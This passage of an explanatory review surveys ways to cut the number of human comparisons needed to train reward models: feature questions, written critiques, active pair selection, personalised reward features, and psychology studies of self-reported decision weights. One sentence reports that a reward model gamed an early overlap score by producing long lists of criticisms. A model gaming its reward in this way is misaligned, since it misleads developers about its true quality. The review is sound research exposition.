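This is fairly direct evidence, because the students had their own preferences and tested the result with later choices. However, 20 pairs with feature questions give 40 answers, while the students made only 20 plain comparisons. Another 20 comparisons might have helped as much as the feature questions did.

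### Judging every feature and inferring what doesn't matter

A rater who names only the most important feature doesn't say how they judged the others. Peng and colleagues asked about every feature. After choosing between two mushrooms, a rater also said which had the better size, colour and so on.

Their reward model has two layers. The first gives a value to each form a feature can take, for example to a pleasant, neutral or stinky smell. The second multiplies these values by weights and adds them up. A choice between whole mushrooms trains both layers through the usual Bradley–Terry penalty. An answer about smell adds a similar penalty, which depends only on the values of the two smells. The total is

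total penalty = (1 − β) × penalty on choices + β × penalty on feature answers

where β sets how much the feature answers count. Peng and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best.

With six features, each pair provides seven answers to learn from instead of one. The feature answers train only the first layer, though, so they can show that a rater prefers a pleasant smell to a stinky one, but not how much smell matters relative to colour.

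The program's data come partly from the rater's choices and partly from her written description of what mattered to her. The program treats any feature she leaves out as irrelevant, so it swaps that feature's values between the two items and records the same choice for the new pair. If she mentions one feature out of six, there are 31 ways to swap some or all of the other five, so one comparison becomes 32.

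Suppose the pharmacist chooses answer A and explains only that it is more accurate. The program creates seven new pairs by swapping the two answers' scores for clarity, brevity and caution in different combinations, and records A as the winner each time. Under her real weights, A wins six of them, but B should win by 0.2 points in the pair where only the caution scores are swapped.

One wrong answer in seven is enough to push the fitted weight on brevity towards zero, because A now wins just as often when it is the shorter answer as when it is the longer one. Peng and colleagues reduce this effect by swapping only the values that appear in the pair being judged. They don't assume that an unmentioned feature never matters, so if she mentions brevity when she judges other pairs, the model can recover some of the weight on brevity.

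Peng and colleagues simulated a rater who answered every question correctly and listed exactly the features that mattered. They compared four methods: plain comparisons, comparisons with feature answers, comparisons with descriptions, and all three together. The full combination needed the fewest pairs to learn to identify the best mushroom, and plain comparisons needed the most. The full combination's lead was largest when only one of the six features mattered, which is also when swapping creates the most new pairs. The paper reports learning curves but no overall figure for the number of comparisons saved.

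Peng and colleagues' second test, on choosing flights, used descriptions that real people had written for an earlier experiment. GPT-4, a language model, turned each description into a list of relevant features. Averaged over 20 sets of weights, the full method again needed fewer pairs than plain comparisons did. But the earlier experimenters had given people randomly generated preferences to describe rather than their own, which is presumably why somebody asked for "the longest stop and the fewest number of stops".

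The study of 36 people had the same limitation. Participants learned to read a reward function and calculate how tasty each mushroom was. They then answered 30 questions, five for each of six reward functions. The full method again produced the most accurate reward models, especially when few features affected the reward.

People can therefore apply a given set of weights and describe them well enough to train a reward model. But participants who can look up the weights can't be wrong about their own criteria. They can only misread the instructions or make arithmetic errors.

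This method would also be harder to use with a chat assistant. Swapping the sizes of two mushrooms means exchanging two numbers, but if a reward model reads the text of an answer, someone has to rewrite the answer to change one quality while keeping everything else the same. Peng and colleagues give toxicity as an example of a quality that may be difficult to swap.

### Asking when a feature matters

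All of these methods give a feature the same weight in every context, even though the stakes of a question can change how much that feature matters. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) developed a feature question for this problem and tested it on robots.

Their example is a robot arm working near a stove. Its distance from the stove matters a great deal when the stove is hot and hardly at all when it is off. A rater sees two situations and says in which one the robot better respects that distance, or that they are equal. In the pharmacist's version, she would see two questions with their answers and say which answer was cautious enough for its question.

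The program uses these replies to learn a calibrated feature, a number between zero and one that depends on both the distance and the situation. If the stove is off, every distance should get about the same number. The program fits the numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, using the calibrated feature as the score. Ordinary comparisons then show how much weight each calibrated feature has relative to the others.

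Forsey-Smerek and colleagues simulated a robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The baselines were neural networks that had already learned from ordinary comparisons based on one to 50 other sets of preferences. Both methods then had to learn new preferences from a few comparisons.

When one feature depended on the situation, the calibrated method predicted 80% of new choices correctly after five comparisons, averaged over nine versions of the task, compared with 68% for the best baseline. When all three features depended on the situation, the calibrated method predicted 80% correctly and the best baseline 74%.

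The lead is smaller in the second case partly because the experimenters no longer give the program a hint. When only one feature is affected, they assume that the user can identify it, and they ask all the feature questions about it, while the baseline has to learn which feature it is.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that their method needs a tenth as many preference comparisons as the baselines to reach the same accuracy. This excludes the questions that both methods received beforehand, 100 in the first case and 300 in the second. Suppose the new method needs 10 comparisons and a baseline needs 100. With 100 preliminary questions each, the totals are 110 and 200, a 45% reduction. The reduction approaches tenfold only if the developer reuses the same calibrated features to learn many new sets of preferences.

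The simulated raters also made few mistakes. When two situations differed by 0.2 on a calibrated feature, they picked the right one 98% of the time.

Twelve people answered 100 of these questions about each of two features. The experimenters expected 100 questions to take eight to ten minutes, or about five or six seconds each. Participants then looked at four unlabelled models. Three had been trained on their first 25, 50 or 100 answers, and the fourth was the original feature, which did not depend on the situation.

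Participants rated how well each model matched their preferences, on a scale from 4 to 28. The original feature scored 12.3 on average, and the others scored 19.4, 22.3 and 22.7, in order of the number of answers. Fifty answers therefore seem nearly enough for one feature. But nobody tested whether the models predicted participants' choices, so the ratings show only that people recognised their preferences in the model they were looking at.

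The study also gives a reason to doubt that one person's calibrated features will suit another. Seven of the twelve described the same general preference, that the robot should stay further away from a hotter stove. The other five had their own variants; one wanted the robot to keep a safe distance whenever the stove was on, regardless of how hot it was.

### Written reasons from people

Unlike mushrooms, chat answers have no fixed list of features, so researchers have asked raters to explain their judgements in their own words. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such explanations to train reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing between them.

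Developers usually train these models by rewarding them for choosing the answer that people preferred. Because there are only two answers, a model can often choose the right one for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues compared the models' critiques with people's critiques of the same pairs. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 44% for a smaller reward model with seven billion parameters.

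They therefore added a bonus for giving the same reasons as people. Another language model picks out the main arguments in the human's and the reward model's critiques and measures how much they overlap. The reward model gets nothing for a wrong answer and one point for a right one, plus a bonus if the overlap exceeds one half.

The overlap score has to penalise extra arguments as well as missing ones. An early version counted only how many of the person's points the model had covered, and the model learned to produce long lists of criticisms. The later version worked better, but it still misjudged seven of the 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand.

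The human critiques came from HelpSteer3, a public dataset, and covered about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs. Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the bonus for the other pairs, and kept updating that model as the reward model's critiques changed. In a smaller test within HelpSteer3, human critiques for half of the pairs gave about the same accuracy as critiques for all of them, provided the second model predicted the missing bonuses. Without the second model, giving the bonus on only half the pairs was worse than giving no bonus.

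The smaller of Wang and colleagues' two reward models picked the preferred answer 63.4% of the time on average across seven sets of test comparisons. An otherwise identical model trained without the bonus averaged 61.6%. Wang and colleagues report 64.8% for the model trained with the bonus, but this doesn't match the seven scores they list. The average gain is therefore about two percentage points, though the model trained with the bonus did better on all seven sets, only one of which came from HelpSteer3.

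They also trained a chat model with each reward model and had four language models judge the results. The version trained with human reasons won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%. Its answers were also shorter, so the judges were not simply rewarding length.

People's written explanations therefore contain some information about what makes an answer better. Whether they save effort is less clear, because writing a critique takes longer than choosing an answer, and the model without critiques did not get extra comparisons to make up for this. The gain may also come from rewarding any careful critique, whoever wrote it. A test with critiques written by language models could separate this effect from what the human raters in particular care about.

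### Written feedback from an expert model

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how many fewer judgements are needed when experts give written reasons. They were interested in tasks that only a few experts can judge well, but they used language models as the experts.

In one experiment, the expert was Claude Opus 4.1, which graded short stories by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. In the other, the expert was Claude Opus 4.5, which graded plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for AI safety experiments. In both, the expert wrote detailed comments on a piece of work before scoring it.

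Training starts with a reward model that has learned to imitate the expert's comments and scores. The smaller model trains against it for a few hundred steps. This changes the smaller model's outputs, and the reward model may no longer score them well. The expert therefore comments on a sample of the new outputs, the reward model learns from these comments, and the smaller model resumes training. Christiano and colleagues solved the Pong problem in a similar way, except that their raters only made choices.

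To set an upper limit, Ye and Benton also trained the smaller models directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements. This raised the average score the expert gave the models' stories by 39 points and their research plans by 18. They then measured what share of this improvement each method that used fewer judgements achieved.

| Task | How the reward model learned | Share of improvement | Expert judgements needed |
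|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | No expert feedback | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Stories | Rubrics or examples in its prompt | Up to 35% | Up to 50 times fewer |
| Stories | Further training on fewer comments | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Further training on more comments | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Research plans | No expert feedback | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
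| Research plans | Rubrics in its prompt | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| Research plans | Further training on comments | 100% | 10 times fewer |

For research plans, putting the expert's advice in the prompt did no better than using no advice. Further training on the comments worked in both experiments.

Ye and Benton also tested whether the comments mattered. They trained a reward model on only the scores, using the same number of judgements as in the fourth row of the table. The stories then began to get worse within 200 steps after every update, while the model trained on comments stayed reliable for much longer. In another test, comments without scores worked as well as comments and scores together.

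This suggests that an expert's reasons are more useful than the scores, at least for this purpose. However, the reward model trained on comments also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other gave a score directly. Some of the difference in results may come from this reasoning step, which could make a reward model more reliable even if the expert's comments added little. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and note that results can vary considerably between identical runs.

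Even the less demanding methods would require a lot of work from human experts. The version with the fewest comments on stories began with 3,000 graded stories and added 1,500 in each round. In the study where raters explained their judgements aloud, they took about five minutes per item. At that rate, the first 3,000 comments alone would take 250 hours.

### What simulated raters can show

A simulated rater uses the same list of weights to choose between items and to answer questions about features, so the weights it states can't differ systematically from the weights implied by its choices. This makes simulated raters useful for checking whether a learning method works, and for estimating how many judgements it could save if people knew their own criteria perfectly.

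Basu and colleagues included random mistakes in their simulations, but none of the simulated raters in the driving, mushroom or robot-arm experiments kept leaving out a feature that affected their choices. Such repeated omissions can make the program more confident in the wrong weights.

Suppose the pharmacist names accuracy every time she judges answers A and B, and never realises that brevity affects her choice. The program is given her other weights and has to determine whether her weight on brevity is 0.2, the true value, or zero. On average, each choice she makes favours the true weight by a factor of 1.07. But under the exponential rule, a rater who gave brevity no weight would name accuracy more often, so each time the pharmacist names accuracy, her response favours zero by a factor of 1.17.

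After 40 questions, her choices alone would typically favour the true weight over zero by about 17 to 1. With her answers about features included, the program would instead favour zero by about 36 to 1, so asking her why she chose an answer would have made the reward model worse.

The language models in Ye and Benton's experiments are a different kind of substitute for human raters, because nobody gives them a list of weights. Their comments could therefore misdescribe what determines their scores. But they write the comments first and can base the scores on them. Human raters often choose first and explain afterwards, so their explanations can more easily differ from the real causes of their choices.

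A developer could simulate raters who misreport their criteria and measure how much error each method tolerates. Whether a method would save time in practice also depends on how often real raters leave out a feature that sways them, and how large that feature's weight usually is.

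## Experiments that save comparisons without asking for criteria

Developers can also reduce the number of comparisons without asking raters about their criteria. They can pick more informative pairs, or learn from many raters what people tend to care about and then ask each new person only a few questions. Feature questions are worth asking only if they save more comparisons than these methods do. Random pairs are too weak a baseline, because in the transplant simulations 250 of them did not reach the accuracy of well-chosen pairs.

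### Choosing the next pair

Programs that choose pairs usually repeat one step. In the version that Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Asking Easy Questions*, the program keeps a large sample of possible weightings, as in the self-driving car experiment. For every candidate pair, it calculates the chance of each answer under each weighting. It then scores the pair:

information gain = H(average chance) − average of H(chance)

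H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. H(average chance) is the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the answer, and the average of H(chance) is how unsure the rater would be. The best pair is one where the program can't predict the answer but the rater can give it confidently.

Suppose the program has narrowed the pharmacist's weighting down to two equally likely possibilities, one that favours accuracy and one that favours brevity. It has three pairs to choose from.

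| Pair | Chance she picks the first answer if she favours accuracy | Chance if she favours brevity | Program's uncertainty | Her uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical answers | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One answer better in every way | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| One answer more accurate, the other shorter | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The program asks her to choose between the accurate answer and the short one. If she picks the accurate one, the probability that she favours accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, and the program repeats the calculation with the new probabilities.

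An older rule, volume removal, picks the pair whose answer should eliminate the most probability. Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical items get the highest possible score under this rule, although comparing them provides no information. The rule has worked in practice only because the search usually settles on a different pair, which is often nearly a tie. In their example, a robot has to learn a person's preferred speed, which is known only to be between 0 and 10 metres per second, so the rule picks a comparison between 4.9 and 5.1. Near ties are the hardest pairs to judge, and raters who see the same pair again are more likely to change their answer.

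Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, such as one for the time it takes to answer, and they stop when no remaining question's information gain exceeds its penalty. A developer could similarly measure how long feature questions and pairwise comparisons take, and ask whichever gives more information per minute.

### How much selection saves

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared eight ways of pairing and scoring items. They gave 100 items hidden scores, had simulated raters compare them, and checked how closely each method's estimates matched the hidden scores. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from chess tournaments. After each round, it pairs items whose comparison looks least predictable, measured by p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one item beats the other.

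With about 550 comparisons, only the tournament methods consistently did better than a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs. In a second test that allowed more comparisons, Swiss InfoGain stopped after fewer than 2,500 on average, and random pairs needed more than 17,500, roughly seven times as many, to overtake it.

A reward model would probably gain less. In this simulation each item has its own score, so comparing two items reveals nothing about an item nobody has compared, and a reward model has to score new answers. The pairing rule also favours near ties, so it would rate two nearly identical answers in the table as highly as the pair that separates accuracy from brevity, because p is 50% for both. The simulated raters answered such pairs as often as the experimenters wanted, but people may tire of them.

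Results from training language models are less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on choices between its own answers without a separate reward model. AI judges made these choices. Selecting pairs gave little or no consistent improvement over picking them at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. Selection did stop some training runs with one small model from badly damaging its general abilities.

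This is weaker evidence against selection than it seems. Oh and colleagues tested one rule, which picks the prompts where the model's answers are most uncertain, then the pairs of answers that the model already scores most differently. The reasoning of Bıyık and colleagues implies that the second step is a poor choice, because the model can already predict which answer the rater will prefer. The extra computing time also matters less when judgements are expensive, such as an attorney's at $16 each.

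*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a method that did better. Its reward models learned from batches of 50 selected comparisons, then chose the best of eight answers to new prompts. Two other reward models, rather than people, scored these answers higher than those chosen by models trained with rival selection rules. The lead was smaller over D-optimal design, an established statistical rule for choosing informative measurements.

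### Comparing invented outcomes

To show a rater an informative pair, someone has to find or produce the two items. This can be slow or dangerous if the items are the results of a lockdown policy or an insulin treatment. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) therefore asks raters about invented outcomes.

Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first discuss the task and choose a few measurable features, with a likely range for each. For a lockdown policy, these might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The program draws random values from the ranges to create imaginary outcomes, then asks about the pair on which its current estimates disagree most. The two outcomes differ on at most two features, so each question is a simple trade-off,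 such as how much brevity the pharmacist would give up for a point of accuracy.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulations of a pandemic, diabetes treatment and road traffic, with two different goals for each. They measured how well each reward function ranked 500 simulated runs, on a scale where 1 means the correct order and 0 means no relation to it. For one diabetes goal, a language model wrote a reward function directly from a realistic description of the goal, and that function scored 0.27. When a language model used the same description to answer comparisons, the reward function learned from its answers scored 0.85. Learning from comparisons worked better than writing the function directly for most of the goals, but worse for one traffic goal.

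The language model was apparently better at choosing between outcomes than at writing a formula for them. However, some of the improvement may come from the discussion that produced the features, since the directly written functions did not have this step.

With a simulated rater, learning from invented outcomes took no more comparisons than learning from real ones, and often fewer. But the experimenters had to build a rater that could judge invented outcomes, and they fitted it to the same 500 runs they later used for testing. The main tests also used 1,000 error-free comparisons or 2,000 noisy ones. No people took part, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge outcomes that could never happen.

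### Telling the rater where to look

A rater who compares two items may not take every feature into account. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, allow for this by multiplying each feature's contribution by an attention value β:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₖwₖ(fₖ(A) − fₖ(B))))

A feature with a β of zero has no effect on the choice. The program sets the β values by telling the rater which features to look at, rather than estimating them from the rater's answers.

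In one example, a person shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee, keeping the cup away from a laptop but forgetting to keep it away from people. The program works out which features the demonstrations taught badly and discards its estimates for them. A language model identifies features irrelevant to the task, and the program assumes their weights are close to zero. The information-gain rule then picks pairs that differ on the neglected features, because the program's estimates for those are the most uncertain.

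In simulations, the reward learned this way scored 13.0% higher than the standard method's after five comparisons, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four comparisons.

Merker and colleagues also tested the method on twelve people, who made ten comparisons for each task. Correcting the starting estimates significantly improved the learned reward, as did telling people which feature to look at. Doing both helped more than the two separate gains added together. Participants also found the questions easier when they knew which feature to look at. But the experimenters told participants what the robot should achieve, and told the program which feature was neglected. The study therefore shows that the method can recover assigned goals, but it didn't test whether the method can discover people's own goals.

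If these instructions lead a rater to consider only the distance to people, her answers don't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the instructions helped at first, but results got worse with more comparisons. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

The method also relies on raters following the instruction. Suppose the program asks the pharmacist to consider only brevity when she compares answers A and B. Her weight on brevity is 0.2, so she should pick the shorter answer, B, 69% of the time. But if she can't help judging the whole answer, she picks A 60% of the time. After many such pairs, the program would estimate that weight at −0.1, as if she disliked short answers.

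### Learning features from many raters

So far, the program has learned about one rater at a time. If people's preferences have enough in common, answers from earlier raters can reduce the number of questions for the next one. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, designed the Reward Feature Model for this purpose. It uses the linear score from earlier, but a neural network learns the features from the data:

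reward for person h = w₁ʰφ₁ + w₂ʰφ₂ + … + w_dʰφ_d

The features φ are the same for everyone, but each person has their own weights. The network learns from ordinary comparisons by many raters, so nobody has to name a criterion. Each rater has an anonymous identifier that shows which choices came from the same person. When someone new arrives, the developer freezes the features and fits only that person's weights. This is logistic regression with a few dozen unknowns, which a computer can solve reliably.

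Barreto and colleagues also prove how the accuracy of such a model depends on the number of raters, m, and the number of comparisons each one makes, n. For any given reward model, consider the gap between its average penalty on the collected comparisons and its average penalty across the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ (1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))]

where g = ln(2/δ) and the penalty lies between zero and one. V_within is how much the penalty varies between comparisons by the same person, and V_between is how much the average penalty varies between people. More comparisons per rater reduce only the effect of V_within, so with a fixed number of raters the bound never falls to zero.

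Suppose V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01, and the developer wants 95% confidence. If 100 raters make 100 comparisons each, the bound is 0.043. If the same raters made unlimited comparisons, it would fall only to 0.042. Spreading the original 10,000 comparisons over 1,000 raters lowers the bound to 0.011. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a new rater. When a developer picks the best of many possible reward models, the bound is larger but depends on m and n in the same way.

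Barreto and colleagues tested the model on simulated raters, who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. They did not give the model a list of these properties. After ten comparisons from a new rater, the model predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. It adapted well after thirty comparisons, and more helped only slightly. Two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when their prompts included ten of the rater's choices.

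Barreto and colleagues added personal weights to a reward model that had learned its features without rater identifiers, but the weights did not help. Such a model may never learn a feature that some people like and others dislike, because their choices cancel out.

In a test closer to real use, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of human raters. They trained the Reward Feature Model on the judgements of all but one, then adapted it to the last with 50 comparisons. In most cases it matched or beat a model without personal weights. The test covered only contested choices, because they had removed the examples where nearly all of the reward models agreed.

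### Fifteen comparisons for a new person

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) proposed the same kind of model at about the same time and added a way to select pairs. Their training data form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of answers. Reward factorization splits this table into a short list of weights for each rater and a short list of features for each pair. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, gives a rough first split, which the program then adjusts to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

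The program shows each new person the pair whose score difference is most uncertain. Fifteen pairs chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random pairs. Selection may help more here than in the experiments by Oh and colleagues because the program only has to find a few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than about six features.

The paper's simulated users each had two traits, such as a preference for short answers. Personalised answers beat the original model's 77% of the time after five comparisons, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. The text describes these figures as a measure of how well the reward model predicts choices, but the table labels them as win rates.

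Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers, who made 15 comparisons each. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's usual one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is a good result for so few questions, especially because the program had learned its features from simulated users.

If ten to thirty comparisons are enough to learn a new person's preferences, importance ratings could replace at most 30 comparisons per person, even if everyone reported their weights perfectly. The saving would be larger for a developer who has no suitable features yet, or who needs more accuracy than 30 comparisons provide.

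### Whether the personal weights matter

The volunteers may have preferred the personalised answers for reasons that most people share. Shenfeld and colleagues could have tested this by showing each volunteer some answers based on another volunteer's weights, but they don't report doing so.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by splitting each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They fitted this model to 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between chatbot answers, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. The shared part predicted new choices about three percentage points better than the original reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. For people the model had not seen before, fitting personal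 weights to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and personal weights never beat the shared ones with up to 50 comparisons. They also gave no reliable gain on PRISM, another dataset of real people's choices.

The method can find personal preferences if they are strong enough. When Eldagla and colleagues simulated people with opposing tastes, a single set of weights predicted 52% of choices and personal weights predicted 91%. However, their features came from a frozen reward model that had never distinguished between raters. Barreto and colleagues found that personal weights don't help when the features come from such a model, so a network that learns with rater identifiers from the start might find more personal preferences in the same data.

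Eldagla and colleagues also explain why *LoRe* (2025), an earlier method of this kind, had seemed so accurate. *LoRe* fits non-negative weights on fixed features for each new person. Its published code formatted preferred answers as plain text and rejected answers as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could distinguish them by punctuation. After the correction, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model's.

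### Features without names, and missing features

Even when personal weights predict choices well, they may not show what a person cares about. Suppose the pharmacist's score is 0.6 times accuracy plus 0.2 times brevity. A network could represent the same score as 0.4 times the sum of accuracy and brevity plus 0.2 times their difference. Both versions, and infinitely many others, predict the same choices, so no number of comparisons can show which pair of features she actually uses.

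Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 examine the answers that scored highest and lowest on each feature and suggest a name for it. Some of the names, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled traits the researchers had given the simulated users. With real raters, developers have no such list to check the names against, and a feature may be a mixture that nobody has a word for. In that case, a developer can't ask raters whether their fitted weights look right.

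A new person may also care about something that the shared features leave out. Suppose the pharmacist wants answers to use a drug's generic name, but none of the earlier raters cared which name was used. The network may not have learned a feature that distinguishes an answer with the generic name from an otherwise identical one with the brand name. If so, the two answers get the same score under any weights, and the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, however many times she picks the generic one. The simulated tests could not reveal this problem because the new users had the same kinds of traits as the earlier ones. The pharmacist could describe the missing feature in one sentence if she knows that it affects her choices.

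## What psychology and decision analysis found about self-reported weights

Psychologists have been comparing the weights people report with the weights behind their judgements since about 1960. Early reviewers concluded that people have little self-knowledge. Later researchers found much more self-knowledge, at least for choices between options laid out in a table, and traced some of the earlier pessimism to errors in estimating the weights behind people's judgements. Decision analysts, who help people make complicated choices, found that a badly worded question about weights can produce a misleading answer even from someone who knows exactly what she wants.

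### Estimating a person's weights from many judgements

Policy capturing is the standard method. A judge rates many cases that differ on the same features, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings. Researchers might have the pharmacist rate 100 answers and then fit

rating = b₀ + b₁ × accuracy + b₂ × clarity + b₃ × brevity + b₄ × caution + error

by choosing the b values that make the squared errors as small as possible. Then they would ask her how much each feature mattered and compare the two sets of weights. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, fitted a separate formula to each British family doctor she studied, for their decisions to prescribe certain drugs and their estimates of patients' risk of heart disease. A single formula for all the doctors could have hidden large differences between them. Harries calls such a formula paramorphic,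 which means that it reproduces a doctor's judgements without claiming that the doctor adds up weighted numbers in her head.

The method grew out of the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised and Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgement in 1955. A doctor can't see a disease directly, so she infers it from cues such as blood pressure and age. One set of weights describes how the cues relate to the disease, and another describes how the doctor uses them. If both are linear, her accuracy is roughly a product of three correlations:

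accuracy ≈ predictability of the disease × match between the two sets of weights × consistency of the doctor

Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 meta-analysis covered 249 tasks from 86 articles. Judgements correlated 0.56 with the truth on average, and each of the three factors averaged about 0.8. These figures measure accuracy and consistency, but they also matter for any test of self-knowledge. A consistency of 0.8 means a linear formula accounts for 64% of the variation in a person's judgements. The rest is inconsistency or something the formula leaves out.

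Reward model developers usually need only the second set of weights, because raters' opinions are the only standard for qualities such as good tone.

### Reasons to doubt what people report

Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971. Regressions usually showed that a few cues explained most of a judge's ratings, but judges reported spreading their attention more evenly, overstating the importance of minor cues and understating that of major ones.

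Nisbett and Wilson argued more broadly in 1977 that people explain their judgements with general theories about what ought to matter. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarises their view as saying that people report the causes correctly when their theory happens to be right, and wrongly when the real influence is not obvious. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all of them denied it when asked.

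It is hard to draw conclusions about stated weights from the stockings experiment, because the stockings did not differ in quality and any reason based on quality had to be wrong, whereas the options in a policy-capturing study do differ on the features listed. But the experiment points to a gap in asking raters about specific features. If raters favour whichever answer appears on the right of the screen, a developer who asks them only about accuracy and brevity will not find out.

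People may also know their own policy without being able to put numbers on it. Reilly and Doherty (1992) therefore studied recognition in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* and found that judges could often pick out their own policy from a set that included other people's. This result was more encouraging than those of most studies of reported weights.

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a similar test, in which 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from among their colleagues'. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated themselves than the one researchers had derived from their decisions by regression. Doctors who fail to recognise the derived policy may therefore just find lists of weights hard to tell apart.

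### Teaching people a formula and asking for it back

John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, found a way to know the right weights in advance. Nine students each saw 100 imaginary diamonds with scores from 0 to 10 for cut, colour, clarity and carats. They guessed each price and then saw the true one, which a computer had calculated as

price = 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carats + 500 + random error

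The students never saw this formula. Afterwards they ranked the four attributes by importance. They also gave the least important one 10 points and scored the others in proportion, so that an attribute three times as important got 30.

John and Edwards then priced the diamonds using each student's stated weights and correlated these prices with prices based on the true weights. The median correlation was 0.94 for both the scores and the simple rankings. Weights estimated from the students' price guesses gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.97. Weighting every attribute equally gave 0.76, and counting only one attribute gave 0.86.

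However, three of the nine students stated weights that did not match their own guesses. All three ranked cut first, although carats counted for twice as much and their guesses showed that they had learned to price by carats. John and Edwards suggest that the students may have been repeating something they knew about real diamonds, which is the kind of mistake Nisbett and Wilson described.

This is a harder test of self-knowledge than the mushroom study by Peng and colleagues, whose participants could look up the weights. The students had to learn the weights from examples and then notice what they had learned. But they had learned them deliberately and within the hour, and the weights did not reflect their own preferences.

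In a literature review the same year, *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, John and Edwards (1978) rejected Slovic and Lichtenstein's conclusion, citing many newer studies in which stated and statistical weights agreed closely. In the diamond study, they noted that influential papers in the field, including Nisbett and Wilson's, still cited the older view.

### A hundred choices between homes

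In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each with nine attributes such as size or quality of the plot. They had to wait seven seconds before each choice. They were asked to notice how they were choosing, but were not warned that they would have to report it. They then rated how much they had cared about each attribute on a 100-point scale. Each of the three experiments had about 240 participants after exclusions.

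The main improvement on older work was in how the researchers estimated the revealed weights. Earlier studies had assumed that everybody adds up weighted scores. Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts that people could use alone or in combination:

| Shortcut | How the pharmacist would compare answers A and B |
|---|---|
| Use one attribute only | A wins on accuracy, 9 to 7 |
| Give every attribute that counts the same weight | A and B tie, with 26 points each |
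| Note which option is better on each attribute, ignoring by how much | A gets 0.7 for accuracy and caution, B gets 0.5 for clarity and brevity |

The full weighted sum best fitted the choices of only 40% of participants. For the others, the older method would have compared accurate reports with the wrong weights.

For each person, the researchers correlated the nine stated weights with the nine revealed ones. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments with homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. For films, 15% of people used a single attribute, and excluding them lowered the average to 0.52.

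Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people know no more about their own judgements than an outsider could work out. New participants each saw all 100 choices that one earlier participant had made and estimated that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. Their average correlations were lower than the original participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The original participants therefore knew something that they had not inferred from those choices or from common sense. They may have observed their own thinking, or remembered earlier choices that the observers knew nothing about.

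Decision scientists had not expected this result. When the researchers described the homes experiment to 147 of them, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. The highest prediction, made by three of them, was 0.80.

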